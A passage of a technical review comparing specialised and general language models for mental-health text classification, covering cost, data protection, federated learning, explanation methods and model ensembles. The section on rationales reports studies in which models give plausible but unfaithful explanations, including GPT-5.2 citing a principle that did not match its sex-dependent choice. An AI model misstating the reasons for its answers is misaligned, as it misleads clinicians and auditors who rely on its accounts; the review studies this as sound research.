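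The estimate is based on mathematics, science and games, not on sorting texts. The cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate is probably a better guide for sorting short posts, which general models could already do fairly well in 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. It includes the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, which can make a model with a lower price per token cost more per answer.

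The next table shows how a price cut affects the original example, in which the fixed cost is $20,000 and the specialised model costs $0.0001 per text.

| Fall in the general model's price | Cost per general call | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.002 | 10.5 million |
| 4.7-fold | $0.00043 | 61 million |
| 10-fold | $0.0002 | 200 million |
| 13-fold | $0.00015 | 371 million |
| 20-fold | $0.0001 | never |

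The break-even volume rises much faster than the price falls because the saving per text shrinks towards zero. The specialised model's running cost should also fall, but more slowly, since Roodman and Bye estimate that computing gets cheaper about a sixth as fast.

The estimate tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so a team benefits from most of this fall in price only by switching to newer models. Each switch requires a new test on labelled data, and a provider may force a switch by withdrawing the old model. If a $3,000 test set can be reused, retesting costs little more than staff time.

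For most mental-health services, saving money on model calls is a weak reason to build a specialised model. The financial case is stronger for a platform that screens hundreds of millions of posts, or for an institution that already has labelled data.

### Sending clinical text to an outside company

Data protection is often a stronger reason than cost to avoid a frontier model. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) regulates how healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors use identifiable health information. A hospital that sends patient notes to the company that runs the model generally needs a contract limiting what the company may do with them. HIPAA often does not apply to forums or wellness apps unconnected to a healthcare provider, although other laws may.

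The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. A hospital needs a legal ground for using the data and a contract with any company that processes it on the hospital's behalf. It also needs safeguards if the data leaves the European Economic Area, and it must assess the risks before processing health data on a large scale.

Before sending notes to a model provider, a hospital needs to know where the provider's servers are, how long the provider keeps the text, who can read it and whether the provider trains models on it. Removing names helps but may not be enough, since a psychiatric note can identify someone through their job, their relatives or an unusual event. Under the GDPR, data that someone could still link back to a person remains personal data.

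A hospital that runs a model on its own machines avoids sending notes to a model provider and controls which version it uses. But it still needs a legal ground for screening patients' notes and has to decide who sees the results. Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fed-XLM-R* that a technical privacy method does not by itself satisfy HIPAA or the GDPR. They list consent, data minimisation, access control, encryption, audit logs and breach-reporting procedures among the other requirements.

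### A specialised model on a phone

Some developers go further and keep the text on the user's device. In *MENTA*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the six Reddit tasks that Xu and colleagues had used to test GPT-4. They ran the fine-tuned model, Menta, on an iPhone 15 Pro Max with its parameters stored at four bits each, which took up about 3 GB of the phone's 8 GB of memory. Menta classified a single post in 5 to 13 seconds and a user's combined posts in 20 to 28 seconds, with long texts cut to 6,000 characters. That is fast enough to check a user's own posts but slow for screening everything they read.

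The researchers report that Menta was more accurate than two larger fine-tuned models on stress and depression, but they compared different measures. Menta's scores in that comparison are plain accuracy, while the larger models' scores match the balanced accuracy that Xu and colleagues reported. The next table gives both measures for Menta and Xu and colleagues' balanced accuracy for MentalRoBERTa, though the test posts may not be exactly the same.

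| Task | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | Menta, accuracy | Menta, balanced accuracy | MentalRoBERTa, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, yes or no | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Depression, yes or no | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Depression, four levels | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Suicidal thoughts, yes or no | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Suicide risk, yes or no | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
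| Suicide risk, five levels | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

On the four-level depression task, Menta's accuracy of 0.75 was about the same as the larger models' 0.75 and 0.76, but its balanced accuracy was only half theirs. A program that always answered "minimal" would have been almost as accurate. Menta was useful for detecting stress and moderately useful for detecting depression, but too weak on suicide risk to rely on. MentalRoBERTa had higher balanced accuracy on all six tasks with about a thirty-fifth of the parameters, so an encoder would be the obvious alternative for a phone, but the researchers did not test one.

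On the same phone, the original Qwen3 also needed about 3 GB of memory and took 5 to 28 seconds per input. Without fine-tuning, it scored 0.56 on stress, against Menta's 0.82. Both models kept the posts on the phone, so fine-tuning improved accuracy but not privacy.

Keeping the text on the phone also limits how the app can use the result. An alert to a relative or a crisis service discloses sensitive health information, even if the post itself never leaves the phone.

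### Training across institutions without pooling notes

A hospital that wants a specialised model may have too few labelled notes of its own. Federated learning allows several hospitals to train one model without sharing their notes. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on local data and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server averages the changes, updates the model and repeats the process.

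The returned changes can still reveal something about the notes. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how much any single example can change the parameters and by adding random noise. Its guarantee covers every possible outcome of training:

probability with a given record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, any outcome is at most about 2.7 times as likely with a person's record included as without it, apart from the small allowance δ.

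Karthiga and colleagues simulated this approach by dividing one public English dataset among ten imaginary sites. The dataset has 2,101 mental-health questions labelled "anxiety", "depression" or "normal", 420 of them for testing. None came from real patient records. Their model, Fed-XLM-R, uses a multilingual encoder with 270 million parameters. The sites trained only small added layers, which make up 0.87% of the model, so the noise affected far fewer parameters. Accuracy was 0.923, compared with 0.891 when the sites trained the whole model with noise.

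The loss of accuracy from privacy protection is less clear than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports an accuracy of 0.923 at ε = 1, compared with 0.928 for a model trained on pooled data, a difference of about two test questions. But in the paper's analysis of privacy budgets, accuracy was 0.883 at ε = 1 and 0.920 without privacy protection. The loss could therefore be anywhere from half a percentage point to nearly four. The researchers also chose the noise settings using held-out data that appears to be the test set, which would inflate the results.

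The claimed privacy budget is also doubtful. Each site trained on about 168 questions for 250 steps, with batches of 32 and noise half as large as the maximum effect of one example. By the standard definition, even one step at these settings exceeds ε = 1 at the researchers' chosen δ, so the real guarantee must be much weaker than claimed.

They also tested whether the model memorised a planted phrase. Their measure of memorisation rose about a thousandfold over 50 rounds of ordinary training but stayed flat with the added noise. This suggests the noise limited memorisation, though testing one phrase cannot establish that every record was safe.

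Storing the finished model's parameters as 8-bit integers reduced the time per answer from 1.97 to 0.52 seconds on a slow processor, with no reported loss of accuracy. The researchers did not test the model on phones or across a network of real hospitals. Fed-XLM-R shows how the parts of such a system could work together, but it is weak evidence about accuracy or privacy in a real health service.

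### Privacy without specialisation

Until recently, a hospital that could not send notes off-site had little choice but to train its own small model. Now it can run a general model locally. In the Oxford study, Gemma3-27b ran on a single 16 GB graphics card, so the trust could keep its notes private without fine-tuning a model.

A specialised model does not necessarily keep data private either. A team that fine-tunes GPT-4o-mini, for example, has to send OpenAI its labelled texts and then every new text it wants to classify.

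Fine-tuning on patient notes can create a new privacy risk, because the model may memorise parts of the notes. A hospital could share a prompt-based self-harm classifier by giving others the name of a public model and a prompt that contains no patient text. Before sharing a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on its notes, it would have to check whether someone could extract patient information from the parameters.

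## Examining the explanations

Interpretability is another common reason for preferring a small specialised model. *multiMentalRoBERTa* (Islam, Fields and Madiraju, 2025), for example, describes its fine-tuned version of RoBERTa-large as interpretable. But "interpretable" can mean at least three things: the model is a rule that a person can read, its parameters are open to inspection, or it writes out reasons for its answers. Anyone can download and inspect the parameters of RoBERTa-large, but there are about 355 million of them and they don't form a rule that a person can read. The same is true of much larger downloadable models.

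### Readable rules, inspectable parameters and written reasons

A linear model over words has a rule that people can read: it multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word appears, then adds the results to a starting value. Suppose a model for detecting depression starts at −0.5 and gives "hopeless" a weight of 1.2 and "tired" a weight of 0.4. A post with "hopeless" once and "tired" twice scores −0.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 82%. This is the model's full calculation, and anyone can repeat it. With 10,000 words and seven categories, as in the Kallstenius study, such a model would have 70,000 weights, which would be tedious but possible to read.

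A model can be hard to interpret even when its final step is simple. Islam and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, but its inputs were the 1,024 numbers that RoBERTa produces for each text. None of those numbers stands for a word or a symptom, so a reader cannot interpret the weights.

Parameters are hard to inspect because a single unit inside a language model can respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across many units, as *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) explains. This can be done in large models too. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studied the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The researchers recorded the model's internal values as it processed 51 symptom descriptions from sources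 such as the DSM-5, then averaged them into one pattern each for mood, physical symptoms and suicidality. The patterns predicted which of these three groups clinicians had assigned to 423 new passages from a memoir, a handbook and Reddit.

A single "depression" pattern separated depressive passages from descriptions of happy moments with an AUC of 0.789, which is modest for such a strong contrast. In a pilot, one source stood apart from the others only because it used bullet points, so the researchers had to rewrite every text in the same style. The study also does not show that Gemma uses these patterns when it answers a question about depression, because information can be present inside a model without affecting its answer.

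Generative models of any size can also write reasons for their answers. Users of a commercial frontier model usually have little other evidence of how it reached an answer, because the company keeps the parameters private.

### Scoring the words

The usual way to explain an encoder's answer is attribution, which gives each word a score for how much it moved the output. Islam and colleagues used a form of integrated gradients. A model receives each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the score for a label changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. The gradient at the actual text can be misleading. If a post contains three explicit statements about suicide, the model may already be almost certain, and a small change to any one of them barely moves the score. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a neutral input, such as a text of blank tokens, and averages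 the gradients along a straight path to the real text:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the model's score for the label, xᵢ is one of the numbers that represent the text, and bᵢ is the matching number in the neutral input. The value α runs from 0 at the neutral input to 1 at the real text. Software approximates the integral by averaging over a few dozen steps, then sums the results for the numbers that represent each token.

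Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, so F = x₁ × x₂. Both inputs are 1, and both are 0 in the neutral input. At any point on the path, the gradient for x₁ equals α, which averages 0.5. Each input gets an attribution of 0.5, and as always, the attributions add up to the full change in the score, here from 0 to 1. However, neither input has any effect alone, and the attributions do not show that.

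SHAP, another common method, measures how much adding a word to different combinations of the other words changes the output, and averages the changes. Suppose a classifier gives a blank text a 5% probability of suicidal ideation, "suicidal" alone 80%, "not" alone 5%, and "not suicidal" 20%. Adding "suicidal" raises the probability by 75 points if it comes first and by 15 points if "not" is already there, so its average contribution is 45 points. Adding "not" changes the probability by 0 points if it comes first and by −60 points if "suicidal" is already there, an average of −30. The two averages add up to 15 points, the difference between the blank text and the full phrase.

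A text with 20 words has more than a million possible combinations of words, so software tests only a sample. SHAP needs only the model's outputs and can therefore work through a paid interface, but each combination requires another paid call. Small models have an advantage here because attribution is much cheaper when they run on a local machine.

### The word lists for depression and suicidal ideation

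Islam and colleagues trained multiMentalRoBERTa to sort texts into stress, anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, suicidal ideation or none of these. On about 700 test texts, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5 with a prompt. The labels for depression and suicidal ideation came mainly from the forum where a person posted, which favours a fine-tuned model. multiMentalRoBERTa labelled 14 of the 84 suicidal posts as depression and 19 of the 232 depression posts as suicidal.

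To study this confusion, the researchers listed the words with the strongest attributions in each group of posts.

| Posts | Words that pushed towards "suicidal" | Words that pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal, correctly labelled | dying, suicide, kill, death, an expletive | goodbye, family, problems, assaulted, account |
| Suicidal, missed | cutting, insane, dead, therapist, thought | lived, broke, stuttering, school, better |
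| Depression, wrongly labelled suicidal | suicidal, suicide, killing, hotline, feelings | manipulative, embarrassing, care, excited, option |

The lists show that the model relies heavily on explicit words about death and suicide. This explains some of its false alarms, since people also use these words when they mention a hotline or worry about a friend. The model classified one post labelled "depression" as suicidal when it mentioned a suicide hotline and long-lasting distress. Islam and colleagues consider that error clinically favourable, and the forum label may have been wrong.

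The lists do not show which words are signs of suicide risk. "Goodbye" counted against a "suicidal" label, though a clinician might well find the word worrying. If the lists come from the test set, the row for missed posts is based on only about 15 posts, so a word such as "stuttering" may come from just one of them. The lists also leave out the context that gives a word its meaning.

Word scores can also miss shortcuts that don't depend on any single word, such as text length. Half of the stress texts in this dataset had 26 words or fewer, while the median depression text had 119, so length alone could help the model tell them apart. Training a classifier on length only would show how well it separates the two groups. Islam and colleagues do not report doing this, or removing the listed words to see whether the predictions changed.

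### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

A written rationale is easier to follow than a list of word scores. If GPT-4 labels a post "depression", it can add that the writer has lost interest in friends and sleeps badly. The rationale is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A plausible rationale can be unfaithful, because the model could have chosen the label based on one word and still written the same sentence.

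Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give several reasons to doubt a language model's explanations of its answers. The model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, and has no record of how it reached its answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Readers often find explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong, and a lay reader may accept technical language that a doctor would recognise as mistaken. High ratings from readers are therefore evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

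### The deletion test

A deletion test checks whether an explanation is faithful by removing the words it cites. In an invented example, a model reads "Work is busy and my sister is visiting, but nothing feels worth doing and I can't sleep," labels the text "depression" and cites "nothing feels worth doing".

1. Record the model's probability for "depression" on the full text.
2. Remove the cited words, run the model again and record the new probability.
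3. Remove the same number of words from elsewhere in the text, as a control.
4. Give the model only the cited words, to see whether they are enough to produce the answer.

| Text given to the model | Probability of "depression" |
|---|---|
| Full text | 88% |
| Without "nothing feels worth doing" | 42% |
| Without "my sister is visiting" | 86% |
| Only "nothing feels worth doing" | 80% |

Removing the cited words lowers the probability by 46 points, compared with 2 points for the control, so the explanation passes. If the model had cited "I can't sleep" and removing those words had left the probability at 87%, the explanation would have been plausible but probably not faithful.

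The result of a deletion test is less clear when a text contains two strong signs. If either is enough for the model's answer, removing one won't change that answer, even if the model used both. Deletion also produces odd sentences unlike the model's training text. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that deletion tests are unreliable for large generative models, which may change their answer because of a missing comma, or still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is removed. Repeating each run and comparing the result with several random deletions reduces these problems but does not remove them.

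### Deletion tests on classroom transcripts

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) ran larger deletion tests, though on transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. Observers had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each 15-minute segment from 1 to 7. The researchers fine-tuned eight encoders on 4,775 segments and used SHAP to find the ten most influential sentences in each of 1,230 test segments. They also prompted nine general models to score the segments and list the ten sentences that mattered most. They call these lists rationales, but they did not test free-form written reasons.

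The researchers then removed the ten sentences one at a time and had the same model score the segment again. The table gives the average change in score per sentence for six of the models.

| Model | How the sentences were chosen | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT-base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
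| Qwen3, 235B | model's own list | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | model's own list | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | model's own list | 0.003 | 0.002 |

These figures only weakly support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the models' lists. The largest change came from Qwen's own list, and the average change across all models was almost the same for SHAP (0.018) and the models' lists (0.017). The changes are also tiny. Removing all ten sentences moved BERT-large's score by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Because the researchers averaged rises and falls together, some larger effects may have cancelled out.

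The researchers' stronger evidence comes from swapping the lists between the two types of model. Removing just the top sentence that SHAP had picked for an encoder often changed the general models' scores, whereas removing sentences on the general models' lists had little effect on the encoders. But the researchers did not apply SHAP to the general models, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the model type.

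The fine-tuned encoders were also barely worth explaining, because their average error was between 0.96 and 1.00 points, no better than the 0.96 that would have come from giving every segment the same middling score. We can learn little about good teaching from a faithful explanation of such a model. It makes sense to check that a model beats a trivial baseline before trying to explain it.

### Rationales that misstate the reason

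Another way to test a rationale is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 general models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in age. Most of the cases were descriptions built from tables of health or business data, and none were mental-health texts. Five other language models saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with its explanation and once without. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

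gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 80% accurate without the explanation and 86% accurate with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide.

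But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight on, killing four men instead of four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

The smallest models had the highest share of misleading explanations, at 15% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 13% for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, compared with 6% to 8% for their larger versions and for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. For written explanations, then, this study found roughly the opposite of the claim that smaller models are more interpretable.

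### Finding the evidence for depression symptoms

In *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024) trained models to decide whether a Reddit post showed any symptom of depression and, if so, to quote the sentences that showed it. Their largest test set had 223 posts with symptoms and 1,112 without. One fine-tuned model, WT5, gave the label and the quotation together. Other systems used an encoder for the label and a separate generative model for the quotation. Word overlap in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the quotations matched the annotators' passages.

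| Model | Accuracy | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| WT5, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| MentalBERT for the label, T5 for the quotation, both fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted with 60 examples | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted with 60 examples | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Always answering "no symptom" would have been 83% accurate. GPT-3.5 found slightly fewer of the posts with symptoms than WT5 (200 against 209) and raised about twice as many false alarms. Only 1.5% of its quotations failed to match the post exactly, so the low overlap means that it chose different passages than the annotators did. Fine-tuned models can learn how much text the annotators tended to mark, which 60 examples may not convey.

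The fine-tuned models needed more data to learn to quote than to label. With 200 training posts, they already scored above 0.9 on the labels, but their quotations kept improving until about 2,000 posts.

Two psychologists and a speech therapist then rated 209 of WT5's quotations. Individually, they found 73%, 53% and 77% of them relevant, but only 86 quotations were rated relevant by all three. They did not rate GPT-3.5's quotations, so the study does not show which model clinicians would prefer.

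None of these scores measures faithfulness. When MentalBERT assigns the label and T5 selects the quotation, the quotation cannot show how MentalBERT reached the label, though it may still point a clinician to the right sentence.

*A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025) tested stronger general models on 1,017 posts. Mental-health professionals had marked the phrases that showed depression and labelled each post with one or more of 12 symptoms. The models had to explain why a post did or did not show depression, citing phrases and symptoms.

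| Model and prompt | Marked phrases found | F1 on symptoms | Coherence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 62% | 0.55 | 4.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no examples | 46% | 0.59 | 4.94 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 58% | 0.59 | 4.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 57% | 0.63 | 4.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with examples | 45% | 0.59 | 4.95 |

GPT-4.1 rated every model's explanations, including its own, as almost perfectly coherent, but the explanations left out 38% to 55% of the phrases that the professionals had marked. For one post by someone who went days without eating, GPT-4.1 named four of the five symptoms that the professionals had chosen, missed difficulty concentrating, and added fatigue and loss of interest.

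Bolegave and Bhattacharya use "faithfulness" for the share of expert-marked phrases that a model quotes, but this measures agreement with experts, which is closer to plausibility. The measure does not penalise a model for quoting too much, so a model that repeated the whole post would score 100%. Their study included no fine-tuned model and used different posts and measures from those in Bao and colleagues' study, so the two sets of results cannot show whether specialised models still quote better than newer general ones.

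### Designs that a clinician can check

A system can be easier to check if it identifies symptoms before it gives an overall answer. For each symptom, a model answers yes or no and quotes a passage. A fixed rule then combines the answers, so the last step is readable even if a very large model found the symptoms. For a major depressive episode, for instance, the DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. If a model finds exactly five, but a clinician sees that the quotation for "fatigue" is about a newborn baby, the clinician can remove that symptom, which brings the count to four and changes the result.

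The symptom list fully explains the final answer only if the answer depends on nothing else. If the model also uses the full text when it decides, the list may be an incomplete explanation. People also rarely say in a post how long a symptom has lasted, so a symptom count from one post is not a diagnosis.

Several projects supply parts of such a system. *ReDSM5* (2025) contains 1,484 Reddit posts in which a licensed psychologist marked the sentences that supported or contradicted each of the nine symptoms and briefly explained each decision. The contradicting sentences are useful because a clinician also needs to see evidence against a label. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), a review, describes prompts that split the task into stages, including detecting depression and rating its severity on the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire. It also describes a system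 that retrieves evidence from interview transcripts before making a prediction.

Li, Li and Gao (2026) entered the same suicide-risk competition as Feng and colleagues with a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, described in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*. The model compares each post with written definitions of the competition's risk levels and factors. It selects phrases as evidence by their position in the post, so it cannot invent a quotation. In held-out tests, 77% of its phrases matched ones that the annotators had marked, and it found 78% of the marked phrases. The researchers caution that even an exact quotation may not have driven the prediction, because the model had read the whole post.

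Quotations are quick to check, and ordinary software can confirm that each one appears in the note. They help much less with missed cases. Bao and colleagues' models quote passages only for posts they label positive, and Li and colleagues' system returns no phrases for the lowest risk level. If either wrongly labels a severe case negative or lowest-risk, the clinician sees no passage that might reveal the mistake.

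### Choosing an explanation for its purpose

Developers looking for shortcuts need to know what affects a model's output across many texts. Linear weights and attributions are useful here because they can reveal unexpected words, such as forum vocabulary. Developers then have to test whether the model relies on these words by masking them or using text from another source. Written rationales are less suitable, since a model that relies on a post's length may still write a sensible paragraph about symptoms.

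A clinician reviewing a single case needs evidence that is quick to verify. A quoted passage can help even if it did not cause the prediction, because the clinician can judge its content. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating rationales as arguments for people to evaluate, and having the model present evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. However, a fluent argument may make a wrong label more convincing. Researchers could measure this by giving clinicians the same cases with and without explanations, including cases the model got wrong, and counting how many of the errors the clinicians catch. Bao and colleagues asked only whether the quotations were relevant.

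To investigate a harmful decision or check for unequal treatment, an auditor needs to reproduce the model's behaviour, which requires the exact model version, the input, the prompt or threshold, and the original output. The auditor can then change one detail, such as the patient's sex, and run the case again. This could reveal an inconsistency like GPT-5.2's even when the rationale does not show it. The saved rationale shows what the clinician read at the time, but it is weak evidence of why the model gave its answer.

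A downloadable model is easier to audit because an institution can keep the exact version. This is true of both Gemma and RoBERTa, but RoBERTa is smaller, so it costs less to run on thousands of altered cases.

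## Combining the models and relying on them in use

A team can also combine models by averaging their outputs, having a small model pass doubtful texts to a large one, using a large model to label training data for a small one, or running a small classifier alongside a chatbot. These arrangements can save money or catch errors, but the service then depends on every model involved.

### Averaging the outputs

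In *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (October 2026), Kallstenius's group extended its earlier comparison of a word-counting classifier with GPT-4o-mini. Some of the researchers work for the company NeuroPrism. The group used 60,889 Reddit and Twitter posts in nine categories: the seven from the earlier study plus attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and autism. The labels are inferred from the forum or from what writers said about themselves. The researchers trained on 42,622 posts, chose the weights for averaging on 6,089 and tested on 12,178.

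The study averaged two specialised models, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and a support vector machine, which relies on word counts and is not a language model. The study tested the unadapted GPT-4o-mini only by itself, so it does not show whether adding a general model to a specialised one helps.

| Model | Accuracy | "Suicidal" posts missed, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, unadapted | 58.7% | 650 (32.5%) |
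| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 88.6% | 181 (9.1%) |
| Support vector machine | 91.9% | 40 (2.0%) |
| Weighted average of the last two | 93.8% | 37 (1.9%) |

In the first version of the manuscript, the fine-tuned model scored 74.5%. The researchers had trained it to answer with the name of a category but tested it by asking for a letter that stood for the category. When they tested it in its training format, it scored 88.6%. They also used this format for the unadapted model, which might have done better with a prompt written for it.

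The average gives each category a score:

score = (1 − w) × classifier's probability + w × GPT's vote

Here w is the weight on the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. In the version in the table, GPT's vote is 1 for its predicted category and 0 for all others. The category with the highest score wins. The researchers tried different weights on the validation posts and chose w = 0.4.

If the weight is too high, GPT can overrule a classifier that is right. Suppose the classifier gives the right category, A, a probability of p, and GPT chooses a wrong category, B. In the worst case, all the remaining probability, 1 − p, falls on B. The scores are then:

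- A: (1 − w) × p
- B: (1 − w) × (1 − p) + w

A wins if (1 − w)(2p − 1) > w, which simplifies to:

w < 1 − 1/(2p)

The classifier was right and GPT wrong on 917 test posts. On those posts, the classifier gave the right category an average probability of 0.893. At that probability, the right category wins only if GPT's weight, w, is below 1 − 1/1.786, or 44.0%. At w = 0.4, the right category scores 0.536 and the wrong one 0.464. At w = 0.45, the scores are 0.491 and 0.509, so the wrong category wins.

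The same inequality explains why accuracy drops abruptly when the weight passes one half. For the classifier's answer to win, its probability must exceed the classifier's probability for GPT's answer by more than w / (1 − w). That threshold is 67 percentage points at w = 0.4, 82 points at w = 0.45 and 100 points at w = 0.5, a lead the classifier can reach only if it is completely certain. Above one half, GPT therefore wins every disagreement, and accuracy falls to 88.6%, the fine-tuned model's score. The researchers also tested an average that used GPT's probabilities instead of an all-or-nothing vote. Its accuracy reached 93.9% and declined gradually as the weight rose.

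The limit follows from the form of the vote, although the researchers take it as support for giving the classifier most of the weight. If the classifier cast the all-or-nothing vote and GPT supplied the probabilities, the classifier's weight would have to stay below one half. The limit also applies only to posts that the classifier got right. GPT was right and the classifier wrong on another 520 posts, where a higher weight on GPT helps. A team still needs labelled validation data to find the best weight.

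Averaging improved accuracy by about two points, mostly on ADHD, where the share of posts found rose from 66% to 75%. For suicidal posts, the classifier alone missed 40 and the average missed 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .68). The 17.6-fold reduction in the miss rate reported in the abstract is relative to the unadapted GPT-4o-mini.

Averaging cannot help when both models make the same mistake. Both were wrong on 467 test posts, compared with about 110 expected if their errors had been independent. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two models would therefore reach only 96.2% accuracy. Some of the 467 posts may have unsuitable forum labels.

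All these scores may be somewhat too high. The researchers translated a random tenth of the posts into French and back before splitting the data. If they kept the originals alongside the copies, about one test post in eight would have a counterpart in the training data. Their search for near-identical texts found matches for only 1.4% of test posts, but translation changes the wording, so the search could have missed many copies. They also had no author names, so they couldn't make sure that each person's posts stayed on one side of the split.

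### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade runs a cheap model first and sends only some texts to an expensive one. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, a fine-tuned BERT model first classifies each post as suicidal or not. The system keeps BERT's answer if the post is short and the predicted probability is clearly high or low. On a Reddit test set, it kept BERT's answer for 15,681 of 23,200 posts, or 67.6%. Each post's label was based on the forum it came from, either r/SuicideWatch or r/teenagers.

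The researchers tested two ways of handling the other 7,519 posts. In the first, a general model reads each post with three prompts (one sensitive to any sign of risk, one sceptical and one balanced), and the system combines the three answers with BERT's. In the second, a general model fills in a short form about each post, with details such as intent, distress and whether there is a plan. Simple classifiers trained on these forms then vote with BERT.

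| Method for the 7,519 posts | F1 on the suicidal category |
|---|---|
| BERT alone | 97.2% |
| BERT and three prompts | 96.6% |
| BERT and classifiers using the form | 97.4% |

The three prompts slightly lowered F1 on the posts that were meant to need them. They also saved few calls, because running all three on 7,519 posts takes 22,557 calls, almost as many as reading all 23,200 posts once. The saving is substantial only compared with running all three prompts on every post.

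The cascade's apparent gain was much larger on 1,605 synthetic posts that expressed suicidal thoughts indirectly, where F1 rose from 94.7% to at least 99.7%. But every one of these posts was suicidal, so a program that labelled every post suicidal would score 100%. The researchers also sent all of them straight to the second stage, so they did not test whether BERT would have passed them on.

The main danger of a cascade is that the small model confidently labels a severe case harmless, so the large model never reads it. BERT alone missed about 11% of the synthetic posts. The length rule would probably have sent some of them to the large model, since they averaged 420 tokens, but it would not catch short posts. The same problem affects any first filter, including Gemma3-4b in the Oxford self-harm study. A service can estimate how many cases are missed this way by having the large model or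 a person also check a random sample of the texts that the small model settled.

### Training a small model on a large model's labels

Expert labels are often the biggest cost of a specialised model, so some teams have a general model label the training texts instead. They then train the small model to copy the large one, a form of distillation, and can run it cheaply on their own machines.

A small model can reproduce a large model's labels accurately even when those labels are poor. In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026), researchers used a large model to label posts on the social network Bluesky that disclosed mental-health problems, then trained five compact encoders on the labels. The best encoder, DistilRoBERTa, reproduced the labels with an F1 of 0.905. But the labels had an F1 of 0.431 against human judgement, which means that their precision, recall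 or both were at most 43.1%. The encoder's high score therefore doesn't show that it is good at finding disclosures.

A small model trained on a large model's labels can sometimes smooth out random errors in them, because those errors follow no pattern, but it learns the systematic ones. If the large model treats every mention of therapy as a disclosure, the small model will too. The remedy is to have people label a few hundred texts before training, check the large model's labels against the human ones, and test the finished small model on human labels too.

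A large model can also write the training texts. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, researchers fine-tuned a general model, Mistral-small, only on AI-generated notes to find psychiatric concepts in Spanish health records. Its precision was high, and its performance dropped only slightly on data from other settings. Training on about 60% of the generated notes worked nearly as well as training on all of them. A team would still need to check how many cases the model missed.

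The choice of large model can raise a legal problem. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* trained BERT models on labels from general models but excluded GPT-4, because OpenAI's terms prohibit using its outputs to develop competing models. *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends an open-source model for producing the training data. A lawyer would have to judge whether a hospital's self-harm classifier competes with OpenAI, but using an open model with a suitable licence avoids the question.

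### Small classifiers beside chatbots

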